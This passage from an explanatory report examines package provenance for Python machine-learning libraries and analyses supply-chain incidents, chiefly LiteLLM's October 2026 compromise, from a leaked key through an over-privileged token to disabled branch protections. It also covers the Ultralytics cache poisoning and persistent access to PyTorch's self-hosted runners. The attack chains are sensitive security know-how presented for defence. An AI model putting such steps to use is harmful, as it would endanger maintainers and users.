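241,000 × 0.90 ≈ 217,000 in February 2024

377,000 × 0.75 ≈ 283,000 in October 2025

Uploads through Trusted Publishing roughly quadrupled, while other uploads grew by about 30%. Not all of the other uploads came from laptops. LiteLLM's token, for example, was in an automated pipeline, and PyPI's figures don't separate token uploads from pipelines from laptop uploads like Maria's.

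In the 2025 review, just over 20% of uploads used Trusted Publishing and 17% had an attestation. These figures imply that at least 3% of all uploads, or roughly 15% of Trusted Publishing uploads, used Trusted Publishing but had no attestation. One likely reason is that attestations were automatic only for projects that used GitHub's service with the standard publishing tool.

### Do pip and uv check attestations?

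Python package managers don't check where a release came from by default. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested 25 package managers against a simulated hacked registry that inserted malicious code into genuine packages, and recorded whether the code ran. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default. Ryan puts the Python tools pip, uv and Poetry in the group with missing or incomplete verification.

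Checking digests worked better. uv and Poetry detected the tampering if the project had a lock file, which records the exact version and digest of each dependency, while pip needed a lock file and extra steps. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, a November guide from the makers of uv, recommends lock files and recorded digests. This advice assumes that users have already vetted the versions they lock. If someone first adds LiteLLM to a project on the morning of an attack, the lock file will record the digest of the malicious wheel.

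PEP 740 specifies how a registry receives, checks and serves attestations, but not what installers such as pip should do with them. Trail of Bits conceded in 2024 that this "isn't an acceptable end state" and said it was working on a way to add verification to pip through plugins.

The hard part is establishing which workflow should be publishing a package. As Stufft points out, pip could verify a signature on `gpulib` without having that information. If pip gets it from PyPI, it is relying on PyPI and might as well rely on PyPI to send the right file.

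As a longer-term solution, Trail of Bits proposes that the installer record where each package was signed. When a user first installs `gpulib` 1.3, the lock file would record that `release.yml` in `example/gpulib` had signed it. If version 1.4 then arrived with no attestation, or with one from `attacker/gpulib`, the installer would stop and prompt the user. This would catch most uploads made with a stolen token. It wouldn't help on the first installation, and it would interrupt every user whenever a project moved to a new repository. An attacker who took over `release.yml` would also pass the check.

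Almost nobody checks attestations during ordinary installation, as critics point out, but investigators have found the records useful. Nesbitt notes that in the 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a missing attestation distinguished the files uploaded with a stolen token from those released by the project's own workflow. A company that controls its whole build process can also check attestations itself with a published Python library.

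### Can a project refuse token uploads?

PyPI apparently doesn't let a project turn off API tokens when it adopts Trusted Publishing. PyPI describes Trusted Publishing as complementing tokens, and its instructions don't include a switch that disables them for a project. A maintainer can delete their own tokens after registering a workflow, but a co-maintainer may still have one.

William Woodruff, who co-wrote PEP 740, defended tokens in the online discussion *NPM to implement staged publishing after turbulent shift off classic tokens*. He argued that Trusted Publishing doesn't suit everyone, such as a person who runs a private server at home. That is a good reason for PyPI to keep supporting tokens, but it doesn't explain why a project that never uses them should have to accept them. An optional setting to refuse tokens would probably have blocked Mistral's malicious release, if the worm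 used a token as the evidence suggests.

npm is moving faster. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced a token that can submit a new version but can't release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second proof of identity. npm plans to end direct publishing in January 2027 for tokens that skip that second proof. Python's developers have a similar proposal, PEP 694, which would let maintainers stage a release before it goes public, but as of July they hadn't finished standardising it.

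### The argument over the word "trusted"

The name Trusted Publishing sounds like a judgement about the package. *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?*, a July 2026 EuroPython conference talk, asks in its abstract whether users can rely on "the green checkmark" and warns of an illusion of security.

Woodruff's *You shouldn't trust Trusted Publishing*, on the personal blog ENOSUCHBLOG, calls it a category error to judge the system by whether a person can trust it, because "trusted" refers to trust between two machines. In a passage quoted in LWN's *Woodruff*, the post describes Trusted Publishing as "just a form of authentication" and says that PyPI deliberately shows no green check mark. The author of a malicious package can register a workflow as easily as Maria can.

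Many people will read the name without reading the explanation, though Woodruff is right about how the system works. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes interviews with maintainers, security researchers and package users, which found that people can't tell from a status label alone what it demonstrates. PyPI redesigned its pages partly because of that research.

Other critics object to depending on a few large companies. The forum thread began with a maintainer of dozens of packages who wanted to leave GitHub for Codeberg, a non-profit code host, but would lose Trusted Publishing by moving. Stufft, who was not speaking officially for PyPI, answered that a build service can publish as any project that relies on it, so PyPI needs evidence that the service is secure. Codeberg's own documentation mentioned outstanding security issues in the relevant system. Stufft also said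 that PyPI would never require a particular company's service as long as he had a say. If PyPI had chosen one 15 years ago, he said, it would probably have been SourceForge, and Python developers would since have had to leave it.

The EuroPython abstract suggests revisiting PGP's "web of trust", in which people vouch for one another's keys. Maintainers would then not have to rely on the big platforms, but PyPI had PGP signatures for years and found many of them impossible to verify.

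The Codeberg maintainer settled for restricted tokens. Losing attestations seemed minor, since the maintainer had never worked out how to verify one and didn't expect users to try. The loss matters more now. Stufft said in the thread that PyPI kept provenance deep in its interface and presented it neutrally, to avoid pushing people towards particular platforms. The new pages show full provenance in the sidebar and put warnings at the top. A project that leaves GitHub and returns to tokens can now expect a warning about its loss of provenance, even if its releases are as safe as before.

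## How far do core ML components follow these practices?

Several of the packages machine learning depends on most have recent releases with no provenance on PyPI. On 13 November 2026, PyPI's *PyTorch* page listed 28 wheels for version 2.15.0. PyTorch had uploaded all of them without Trusted Publishing, and none had an attestation.

The table below covers eleven packages and four container images. PyTorch (`torch` on PyPI), JAX and TensorFlow are libraries for building and training models. `triton` compiles GPU code written in a language similar to Python. Hugging Face's Transformers defines the structure of many published models, and vLLM runs language models for many users at once. `flash-attn` is the FlashAttention package, and xformers offers similar building blocks. bitsandbytes quantises models, DeepSpeed spreads training over many GPUs, and cuDNN is NVIDIA's closed-source library of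 neural-network routines. ROCm, in the last row, is AMD's counterpart to CUDA. Most entries come from the projects' release pages on PyPI.

| Component | Release and date of record | Who builds it, and where | Trusted Publishing? | Attestation or signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torch | 2.15.0, 13 November 2026 | Not established | No | None |
| triton | 3.9.0, 7 November 2026 | Not established | No | None |
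| jax | 0.11.2, 17 October 2026 | Not established | Yes | None shown |
| tensorflow | 2.21.0, September 2026 | Not established | No, for the one wheel checked | Not established; PyPI's rules exclude one for that wheel |
| transformers | 5.8.0, 12 May 2026 | Hugging Face; publishing job on a GitHub-hosted runner | Yes | Publish attestation on both files |
| vllm | 0.29.0, 25 November 2026 | Not established for this release; automated pipeline for nightly builds | No | None |
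| flash-attn | 2.8.3.post1, released 11 June 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| xformers, bitsandbytes, deepspeed, cuDNN | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Official PyTorch and vLLM images, NVIDIA's PyTorch image, AMD's ROCm PyTorch image | Not checked | Not checked | Does not apply | Not checked |

"Not established" means the available records don't settle the question. The comparison doesn't cover the release records of components marked "not checked", so those rows aren't evidence of good or bad practice. Some of the other rows may be out of date, because Hugging Face has released newer versions of Transformers since May and vLLM may have a newer release than 0.29.0.

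In its instructions, PyTorch tells users to pull `pytorch/pytorch:latest`, a movable tag, from Docker Hub. For NVIDIA's small Jetson computers, it links to separate wheels and a container. It names two people who maintain them but doesn't say which machines they use for the builds.

### Missing provenance does not mean a laptop build

Missing provenance does not show that somebody built a file on a laptop, because an automated pipeline can also upload a wheel without a signed record.

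PyPI also displays the program that sent each file, but this doesn't show what kind of machine it came from either. For torch, triton, TensorFlow and vLLM, the program was twine, which beginners run on their own computers in the packaging tutorial. But Hugging Face also used twine to upload Transformers 5.8.0, and the attestation shows that the upload came from a GitHub-hosted runner.

The version of Python that ran twine is slightly more informative. All 28 torch wheels, for Windows, macOS and two types of Linux machine, were uploaded using Python 3.14.7. That would fit a single step that collects finished wheels from several build machines and uploads them together. PyPI's *triton 3.9.0* page lists Python 3.11.11 for the four x86 wheels and 3.11.17 for the four ARM wheels, so they were probably uploaded from two different setups, which could be two automated jobs or two people's computers.

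PyPI's *tensorflow 2.21.0* page lists Python 3.8.10 as the version used to upload a Windows wheel, although Python's developers stopped supporting version 3.8 in 2024. The project may have uploaded it from an old container image that it deliberately keeps unchanged, or from a machine that nobody updates. The uploading program supplies the version number itself, so an attacker could fake it.

PyTorch's release script keeps uploading separate from building. Debian's copy of the script, *wheel_to_pypi.sh*, comes from PyTorch 2.6.0. It downloads finished wheels from PyTorch's own download server and uploads them to PyPI with twine. By default it only prints the upload commands, and a maintainer has to turn off this trial mode to publish anything. The script could run equally well on a laptop or in a hosted workflow.

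The script that uploads PyTorch's wheels to PyPI doesn't compare them with recorded digests or check any signatures first. If an attacker had replaced a wheel on the download server, the script would have sent the malicious file to PyPI under PyTorch's name. PyTorch may have changed the process since version 2.6.0.

If PyTorch still works this way, it could run the script in a GitHub workflow with Trusted Publishing and get a publish attestation for each wheel. Users would then know which workflow uploaded the wheel, but not which machine compiled it. To show where a wheel was compiled, the job that compiles it would have to sign it.

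The script also complicates signing at that stage. It removes the CUDA label from the version number, changing `torch-1.8.0+cu102` to `torch-1.8.0`. A wheel records its version inside the file as well as in its name, so removing the label changes the digest, and a signature made on the original wheel would no longer match the file on PyPI. PyTorch would have to build the wheel with its final version number or sign an additional record of the change.

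vLLM is a clearer example of automated builds without attestations on PyPI. vLLM's *nightly builds* describes scripts for the build service Buildkite that compile each wheel in a Docker container and upload it to online storage, in a folder named after the source commit. Users can therefore pick the wheel for a particular commit, but the folder name is only a label. Anyone with permission to write to the storage could put a different wheel there.

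The scripts also keep a `nightly` index and overwrite it with newer builds, so its address behaves like a movable tag. Buildkite can run jobs on a customer's own machines, so its use doesn't establish who controls them. The documentation covers only development builds, but a project with this pipeline probably doesn't compile its main releases on a laptop.

JAX has the opposite combination, with Trusted Publishing but no attestations. PyPI's *JAX* page shows that both files of version 0.11.2 came from a registered workflow, but it lists no attestation for either. PyPI checked where the upload came from, but users have no signed record that would let them repeat the check. Both files contain only Python code, and most of JAX's compiled code is in a separate package, `jaxlib`, which the table does not cover.

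### Projects that publish attestations

Hugging Face publishes attestations for Transformers. The PyPI page for Transformers 5.8.0 shows that the workflow `release.yml` in the repository `huggingface/transformers` published both the wheel and the sdist. It also gives the exact commit, the tag `v5.8.0` and the entry number in Sigstore's public log. A push to the repository started the workflow.

One field records that the job ran on a GitHub-hosted runner, so users can distinguish it from a job on a self-hosted runner. The field describes only the job that published the files, and that job could have downloaded a finished wheel from elsewhere. Hugging Face would have little reason to do that, since the wheel is 10.6 MB of Python code and needs no special hardware to build.

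ONNX, an open format for moving trained models between programs, had a harder task because its package contains compiled code and needs separate wheels for different systems. ONNX publishes attestations from its automated build system and gives users a command for checking them with a small program called `pypi-attestations`. The user supplies the wheel's filename and the repository that should have published it, `onnx/onnx`. If an attacker published a correctly signed wheel from a repository called `attacker/onnx`, it would fail this check. The command verifies one file and does not check the other packages that pip would install with it, so a user who wanted to check everything would have to find the right repository for each of them.

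ONNX tells users that a successful check confirms that its own system "built and published" the file. If ONNX uses the publish attestations that PyPI's standard tool creates, a successful check proves only that ONNX's workflow published the file. The claim about the build may well be true, but users would have to read the workflow to confirm it.

Hugging Face also uses Trusted Publishing for hf-xet, a compiled package for transferring large files. PyPI's *hf xet* page for version 1.8.0 had a provenance section in July 2026, so the release appears to have attestations too.

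Ultralytics had adopted both measures before the 2024 attack, according to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. Martin-Jones works on Google's open-source security team, whose package-information site, deps.dev, also displays PyPI attestations.

### What studies of the wider supply chain measured

A typical AI system contains far more software than the components in the table. Cesarano and Monperrus based their measurements, including the 392 million lines of code cited earlier, on 48 open-source projects. They listed the jobs an AI system needs done, such as storing data for search or keeping track of trained models, and asked a large language model to suggest projects for each. They kept a project only if they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, that somebody used it in production. They then chose a released version of each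 project and traced its dependencies with the usual package managers.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects chosen | 48 |
| Dependencies that the projects declare directly | 4,664 |
| Packages after following indirect dependencies | 11,508 |
| Code in the 48 projects | 82.6 million lines |
| Code in their dependencies | 309 million lines |

For each line in the chosen projects, the dependencies add nearly four more:

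309 ÷ 82.6 ≈ 3.7

Shared infrastructure, such as software for running containers and monitoring servers, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects. A team that checks only its model code and its training library would therefore miss most of the software in the system.

These totals depend on the choice of projects. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the 48 as representative rather than exhaustive, and a language model may favour well-known projects over less visible ones that companies use just as much. The study also counts only direct dependencies for projects in C and C++, the languages in which much GPU software is written. It omits GPU drivers and other software that a program loads only when it runs. On the other hand, no single company is likely to use all 48 projects.

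The study did not measure how many of the 11,508 packages have signatures or provenance. It discusses attestations mainly for trained models. Training the same model twice gives different weights, so an outsider can't confirm an attestation by repeating the training and comparing digests. An attacker who controlled the training machines could produce a malicious model with a valid attestation.

That is a serious problem for models, but it doesn't explain why torch has no attestation. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish trained models from container images and code, which people can inspect or regenerate from source. The claim in their introduction that signed attestations "do not transfer to AI systems" is too broad, since the Transformers and ONNX projects already publish attestations for their packages.

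They also cite LiteLLM as an example of a compromised pipeline that signs its own malicious output, but according to LiteLLM's account, the attacker stole a token from the pipeline and uploaded the wheels from elsewhere.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to count signatures on machine-learning container images or on models in public hubs. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. Chainguard reports that, as of early 2026, only a few platforms, such as NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, offer signed models, and that the usual tools for building machine-learning pipelines don't encourage signing. Chainguard sells software that it rebuilds itself, and it provides no count to support the claim.

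The best recent figures measure a related but weaker practice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licence audit, examined the descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% named the training datasets, and 29.6% named a base model, the existing model from which the publisher made the new one. Some models were trained from scratch and so have no base model to name.

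The publisher fills in these fields as ordinary text, so even a complete description doesn't prove where the files came from. The percentages may also underestimate what users of popular models can learn, because they cover every model in the collection, and only 7.7% of those had at least one "like". Many of the others are probably experiments that hardly anybody downloads.

### Why many core projects have no attestations

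The releases without Trusted Publishing have one thing in common: they are large.

| Release | Total size | Trusted Publishing? |
|---|---|---|
| torch 2.15.0 | 9.0 GB | No |
| tensorflow 2.21.0 | 5.7 GB | No |
| triton 3.9.0 | 2.2 GB | No |
| vllm 0.29.0 | 667 MB | No |
| hf-xet 1.8.0 | 65.5 MB | Yes |
| transformers 5.8.0 | 19.1 MB | Yes |
| jax 0.11.2 | 6.2 MB | Yes |

Seven releases are too few to establish a rule, and `jaxlib` could be an exception. Size should not prevent signing, because an attestation contains only a file's digest, which twine has to compute for the upload anyway. A more likely explanation is that large releases tend to contain GPU code, which their projects compile on release systems they built themselves.

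**Closed source** explains very little of the gap. PyTorch, Triton, TensorFlow and vLLM are open source, and none has an attestation on record for its release in the table. Closed source might matter more for a library such as cuDNN, because an attestation can permanently record the names of a private repository and workflow in a public log, although it doesn't reveal the source code. PyPI's *Producing attestations* tells publishers to read a notice about that log before they start. Some companies may object to the disclosure, but NVIDIA already signs models in NGC, so it has no general objection to signing.

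**Separate download indexes.** FlashAttention gives some support to this explanation, because its recent generations reach users through different channels:

- For the second generation, the project has offered prebuilt wheels on its GitHub release page. The latest version in *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* dates from June 2026.
- For the third, PyTorch serves wheels from its own index. PyPI's *flash attn 3* page contains only an empty 1.5 kB package.
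- For the fourth, the developers publish on PyPI, and a reply in PyTorch's announcement thread confirms that PyTorch won't add it to its own index. In July 2026, PyPI's *Flash Attention CUTE (CUDA Template Engine) implementation* page showed that they had uploaded the sdist of a test version through Trusted Publishing.

Anyone who installs FlashAttention's third generation from PyTorch's index doesn't use PyPI's file, so PyPI's attestations and warnings can't help them. If PyTorch's or FlashAttention's developers registered the empty PyPI package, it still prevents a stranger from claiming the name the way an attacker claimed `torchtriton` in 2022.

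The choice of index may not explain the difference, because the fourth generation is also the newest, and a new package has no old release process to replace. A separate index can't fully explain the PyTorch or vLLM cases either, because both projects also publish their main releases on PyPI. Other indexes can also offer attestations, since PEP 740, the standard behind PyPI's system, is open to them. PyTorch could add support for it to its own server.

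**Build systems other than GitHub's.** This best fits vLLM, which keeps its code on GitHub but runs nightly builds on Buildkite. Buildkite was not on PyPI's October 2026 list of services supported for Trusted Publishing. If vLLM also publishes its main releases from Buildkite, it can't get attestations without changing its process. The list has been growing. PyPI was still reviewing CircleCI's cloud service in June, and CircleCI now gives instructions for Trusted Publishing from it.

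JAX shows that using a supported build service isn't always enough to get attestations. JAX may use an uploader other than PyPI's standard GitHub tool, in which case it would have to add attestations itself.

Public tracking of the problem can miss this distinction. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, a website that follows the 360 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, separates packages whose source host can't yet support attestations from those that could have attestations but don't. vLLM would count as able to publish them because its code is on GitHub, even though its build service may prevent it from doing so.

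Signing costs almost nothing because Sigstore is free. Compiling GPU code is expensive, but a project can get a publish attestation without moving that work to GitHub. It could keep its existing build machines and use a small GitHub job to collect and upload the finished wheels. Even torch's 9.0 GB would fit on a standard runner's 14 GB disk. The attestation would be weaker evidence than full build provenance, but PyPI would count the release as having "full provenance".

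Staff time is probably a bigger obstacle. Someone has to change a release process that already works, test it on dozens of large files and take the blame if the next release fails. None of the projects in the table has published an estimate of that work, so it is hard to tell how much it matters.

pip and uv install torch without checking for an attestation, so users notice no difference when one is missing. If maintainers feel little pressure from users, they might accept attestations that come automatically but put off any that need extra work. The table fits this fairly well. Hugging Face publishes Transformers from a GitHub workflow, where the standard tool creates attestations without extra configuration. PyTorch and vLLM have more complicated release systems and would need to change them.

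This seems the most convincing general explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the projects haven't explained why they don't publish attestations. ONNX's instructions suggest that it expects at least some users to check, and nobody appears to have counted how many do. PyPI's new security tab may also have increased the pressure to publish attestations, because a visitor to the torch page can now see "No provenance found" without opening each file's details. It is too early to tell whether the tab will change what the large projects do.

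A project may change its priorities faster after an attack than under pressure from its users. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted Trusted Publishing after malicious releases of their packages. PyTorch's 2022 incident gave it less reason to do so, because the attacker never needed PyTorch's upload credentials.

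## Does moving the build to a hosted service solve the problem?

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after an attacker stole its PyPI token in March 2026 and uploaded malware from elsewhere. According to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, the company moved releases into a separate repository, adopted Trusted Publishing, made its Docker Hub version tags immutable and began signing its container images.

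On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's new process published malware. It fetched the attacker's source code, built version 1.107.0 from it, signed the result and sent it to PyPI and two container registries, so the attacker didn't have to bypass the process this time.

### From a leaked key to the owner's account

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody committed a configuration file to one of the company's public GitHub repositories. The file contained the master key to a server running LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. Staff soon noticed the mistake and overwrote the commit, but this did not remove copies that other people had already made. Staff also listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

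The key still worked 136 days later. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter Agent Platform and took the agents' GitHub token. The agents only needed a token that could propose changes, but LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organisation.

The attacker had an OAuth token from the GitHub CLI, GitHub's command-line program. GitHub issues this token when a person logs in, and the program uses it to act as that person. On its website, GitHub asks owners to prove their identity again before they make sensitive changes. Wang explains that a command-line token is exempt because its owner gave the second proof of identity at login. The attacker therefore had an owner's access to every repository without another identity check.

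The attacker next added commits to branches of internal repositories. The commits started workflows that collected the secrets available to LiteLLM's automated jobs, including the GitHub command-line tokens of two engineers. The security company Socket independently found traces of this. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) places the workflows 11 days before the release, which gives the same date, 10 October.

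| Credential | Where it was when the attacker took it | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Master key to Agent Platform | A file in a public GitHub repository | Access to the Agent Platform server |
| Organisation owner's GitHub command-line token | Agent Platform, on a server | Full control of every repository |
| Two engineers' GitHub command-line tokens | Among the secrets available to automated jobs | Acting as two engineers with maintainer rights |
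| Tokens for other internal systems | Among the same secrets | Searching those systems for more keys, mainly to AI providers |

None of these came from a laptop. PyTorchKR reports that on the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected the owner's token had appeared in the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Wang's account, which differs slightly, replaces that theory.

The three tokens were still personal login credentials of the kind found on developers' workstations. The GitHub CLI normally creates such a token when a developer logs in on their own computer, so people may well have copied these from their own logins, although Wang doesn't explain how they got there. The owner's laptop could have held an equally powerful token. The malware in version 1.107.0 also searched infected computers for GitHub command-line credentials, which could have given the attacker access to other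 projects.

### How the pipeline came to build the attacker's code

LiteLLM's release repository contains the workflow that fetches the source code, builds it and publishes the results. The attacker first proposed a change that would make the workflow fetch code from a malicious repository. LiteLLM allowed very few people to approve changes there, and the attacker couldn't get the change approved. So the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly.

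One person still had to start a release and another had to approve it. Normally, an authorised engineer starts it and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it, so a remote attacker with an engineer's token could not have approved a release. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, so that it could publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it.

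A two-person rule protects a project only if the two people's credentials are hard to steal together. Here the attacker found both engineers' credentials in the secrets available to automated jobs, and so could satisfy the rule alone.

Wang argues that the stricter rule might not have helped, because an attacker with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit log. A company has an interest in playing down its own last-minute change, but the argument about permissions is convincing because the attacker had just used the owner's token to switch off one protection. The device made an engineer's stolen token less useful, but an owner could edit the setting that required it.

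It is harder to say whether anybody would have noticed. Removing the device rule would have added one more entry to the log, but switching off the restrictions on the release repository also left a trace, and apparently nobody acted on it in time. The release went out at about 4:40 a.m. in California, and the company learned of it more than an hour later. An automatic alarm that woke somebody whenever the release protections changed might have helped more than the device rule.

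### What reached users

PyPI received the malicious files first, and the container registries followed seven minutes later. The times below are in UTC.

| Registry | Malicious artefacts | Available | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | All seven wheels of version 1.107.0 | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub Container Registry | Four tags on each of three images | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
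| Docker Hub | Four tags on the main image | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00. The images on Docker Hub stayed up longest because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry.

Users of the official container image were safe in March, but this time the attack reached them through the tags `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. Making version tags unchangeable protects existing releases, so nobody could have replaced the image behind an older version number. It doesn't stop a project, or somebody in control of its pipeline, from publishing a new version. A tag such as `latest` also has to stay changeable so that it can move to each new release. LiteLLM's private registry for paying customers was not affected.

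The malware ran each time Python started, as in one of the March versions. It stole credentials and, on Linux and macOS, installed a back door through which the attacker could run more code. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Martin writes that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count alone can't establish that. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they could reach.

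### Would a careful user have noticed?

Unlike the malicious releases of `mistralai` and `agent-framework`, LiteLLM 1.107.0 had a matching tag in its public repository, and the code there was clean. PyPI also had an sdist along with the wheels.

Checking the signature on the container image probably wouldn't have helped either. Before the attack, LiteLLM signed every image with the same stored key. LiteLLM's *Verify Docker Image Signature* recommended fetching the matching public key from a specific commit, so that nobody could swap it for another. This helps against an attacker who signs with a different key, but the official pipeline signed version 1.107.0, so a user who followed the instructions would presumably have seen the check succeed.

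PyPI probably held attestations for the wheels, since LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishing, but this is not established, and PyPI has since removed the release. The usual publish attestation would have named the workflow that uploaded the files. That workflow was in the release repository, as it would have been for a genuine release. The attestation would not have mentioned the malicious repository from which the workflow had fetched the code, so a user who verified it would have received no warning.

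The commit in the attestation's certificate would also have come from the release repository. It might have helped someone who read the workflow and noticed the changed address, but few users would think to do that, and they could do it only if the release repository was public. Transformers keeps its release workflow in the same repository as the library, so the recorded commit belongs to the library's own code. LiteLLM had put them in separate repositories to protect its releases. This forced the attacker to take a more conspicuous route, but it also made the recorded commit less useful for tracing the source.

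A fuller SLSA provenance record could have listed the repository that supplied the code. A user would then have had to compare that repository with `BerriAI/litellm`, the expected source. But such a record may be incomplete.

PyPI introduced its provenance warnings 16 days after the attack. The malicious release probably would not have triggered one anyway, because it came from the same repository and workflow as earlier versions. If every wheel and the sdist had an attestation, PyPI would have shown the release as having full provenance.

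Comparing the package with the public source code would have worked much better. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports three files in the wheels that appear in no public commit. They were Python files, so finding them required no decompiler.

The sdist revealed less. Singh compared each of its files with the project's Git history and found that the sdist didn't match the `v1.107.0` tag, whose commit listed the version as 1.108.0. It matched a commit made almost two hours later, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were a harmless line also found in earlier, genuine releases. The fifth was an extra line in the build configuration to copy a folder of additional files into the wheel, but that folder was missing from the sdist.

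Anyone checking the sdist against the tag would therefore have found many harmless differences before reaching the line that mattered. Version numbers and tags often disagree slightly in legitimate projects too. Comparing the wheel with the repository was much clearer, because a new Python file that runs at start-up and exists nowhere in the repository is hard to explain innocently. pip doesn't make that comparison, and neither does PyPI before it accepts a file.

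### What LiteLLM changed afterwards

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, which it temporarily made the owner. It assumed that the attacker had copied every company credential and began revoking them all, even where it had no evidence of theft. This seems the right approach, given the key that was left unrevoked in May.

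The company couldn't suspend publishing until everything was settled. Paying customers were already receiving a fix for a security flaw that it planned to disclose on 27 October, and everyone else would need the fix too.

On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its images. Users had to decide whether to trust a new key from a GitHub organisation that an intruder had recently controlled. A week later, LiteLLM reported that GitHub now showed the commit with the new key as verified, and it added the key's fingerprint to its incident report. Users could then check the key against the commit and the report, though the company controlled both.

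In November the company stopped signing its releases with a stored key. Since version 1.111.0-dev.3 it has used Cosign's keyless signing, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The new signatures also show which workflow signed a release. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the instructions for checking that the signature on a version released on 4 December came from the workflow `release.yml` on the main branch of `BerriAI/project-releaser`.

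That appears to be the same release repository that the attacker altered in October. If LiteLLM had used keyless signing then, and the attacker had pushed the change to the main branch, the malicious image would have carried the expected identity. Keyless signing would have given investigators a public, timestamped entry that they could link to one run of the workflow, but it wouldn't have protected the people who pulled the image that morning.

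Keeping owner credentials off servers and out of automated jobs would do the most to prevent a repeat. Wang draws the narrower lesson that a company must replace any key that may have leaked. Replacing the key would have stopped this attack at the first step, but the next leak may go unnoticed, and then the damage depends on what the leaked key gives access to.

LiteLLM has also opened a private registry that delivers fixes for the most severe flaws before they become public, so that attackers can't study a patch while customers are still installing it. Trail of Bits has reviewed the code and proposed fixes. Both measures deal mainly with flaws in LiteLLM itself and would have done little to stop an attacker who controlled the release workflow.

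### Two older cases: Ultralytics and PyTorch

The Ultralytics attack of December 2024 began with a flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows, rather than a stolen account. According to PyPI's analysis at the time, the workflow ran when an outsider proposed a change, and it treated text written by the outsider as part of a command. The attacker used this flaw to tamper with a cache, a store of saved files that projects often share between jobs to save time. The release job started on a clean machine but then loaded the attacker's files from the cache.

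The first malicious Ultralytics releases came out of the official workflow with valid attestations. As with LiteLLM, a user who verified an attestation would have seen the right project and workflow. The attacker later published a second batch with a leaked API token, which still worked although Ultralytics had moved to Trusted Publishing. Nesbitt notes that those files had no attestations. Investigators learned from this difference that there were two weaknesses, a flawed workflow and a forgotten token, and that fixing one would leave the other open.

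PyTorch's weakness was in its self-hosted runners, the machines that ran its jobs, which it reused from one job to the next. In January 2024 the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski described how they had gained control of some of these runners the year before. GitHub's default setting required a maintainer to approve workflows from first-time contributors, so the researchers first contributed a trivial correction. They could then run their own code on a runner, keep access after the job ended and collect credentials from later jobs. By their account, these credentials would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases. They reported the problem to Meta, the project's main backer, and published nothing malicious.

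GPU projects are especially exposed to this weakness. To test an outsider's change on a real GPU, a project often connects its own machine to the hosted service and routinely runs strangers' code on it. If that machine also compiles releases, or if its jobs hold credentials for publishing them, a stranger may be able to reach the releases or the credentials. A maintainer's laptop doesn't run code from everyone who proposes a change.

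These two cases are old and don't show how Ultralytics or PyTorch works today, but the weaknesses still exist. LiteLLM lost its engineers' tokens because automated jobs could read them, and PyPI was still warning maintainers in 2026 about workflows that outsiders can trigger.

### Which attacks a hosted build stops

A hosted build protects well against tampering on the maintainer's computer. In the hypothetical case of the altered compiler, the malicious routine would not reach users, because the laptop would no longer compile the wheel. Leftover files and uncommitted edits would also stay on the laptop.

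Its value against other attacks depends on how the project has set it up.

| Attack | Effect of a hosted build | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered compiler on a laptop | Stops it | The invented GPU library |
| Stolen upload token | Stops it only if no usable token remains; missing attestations can expose it | Mistral; second Ultralytics batch |
| Code left behind by an earlier job | Stops it on fresh machines that share no cache; leaves it open on reused runners | PyTorch |
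| Outsider's text run as a command | Leaves it open; logs and attestations help afterwards | First Ultralytics batch |
| Compromised tool inside the pipeline | Leaves it open | The Trivy scanner at LiteLLM in March |
| Stolen owner's credential | Leaves it open; logs help afterwards | LiteLLM in October |

Nesbitt writes that with Trusted Publishing, the workflow's identity becomes the publishing credential. The project has fewer secrets to guard, but its security depends more on its GitHub accounts and on every program that runs in the release job.

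Logs and attestations are still an improvement. Durbin couldn't establish when the leaked GitHub token had entered a container image built on a laptop, whereas Wang could publish a step-by-step account of a much more complicated attack two days after it happened. A quick account helps users decide whether they are affected and which credentials to replace, but it doesn't undo the theft. The attacker in October was already testing stolen logins that same afternoon.

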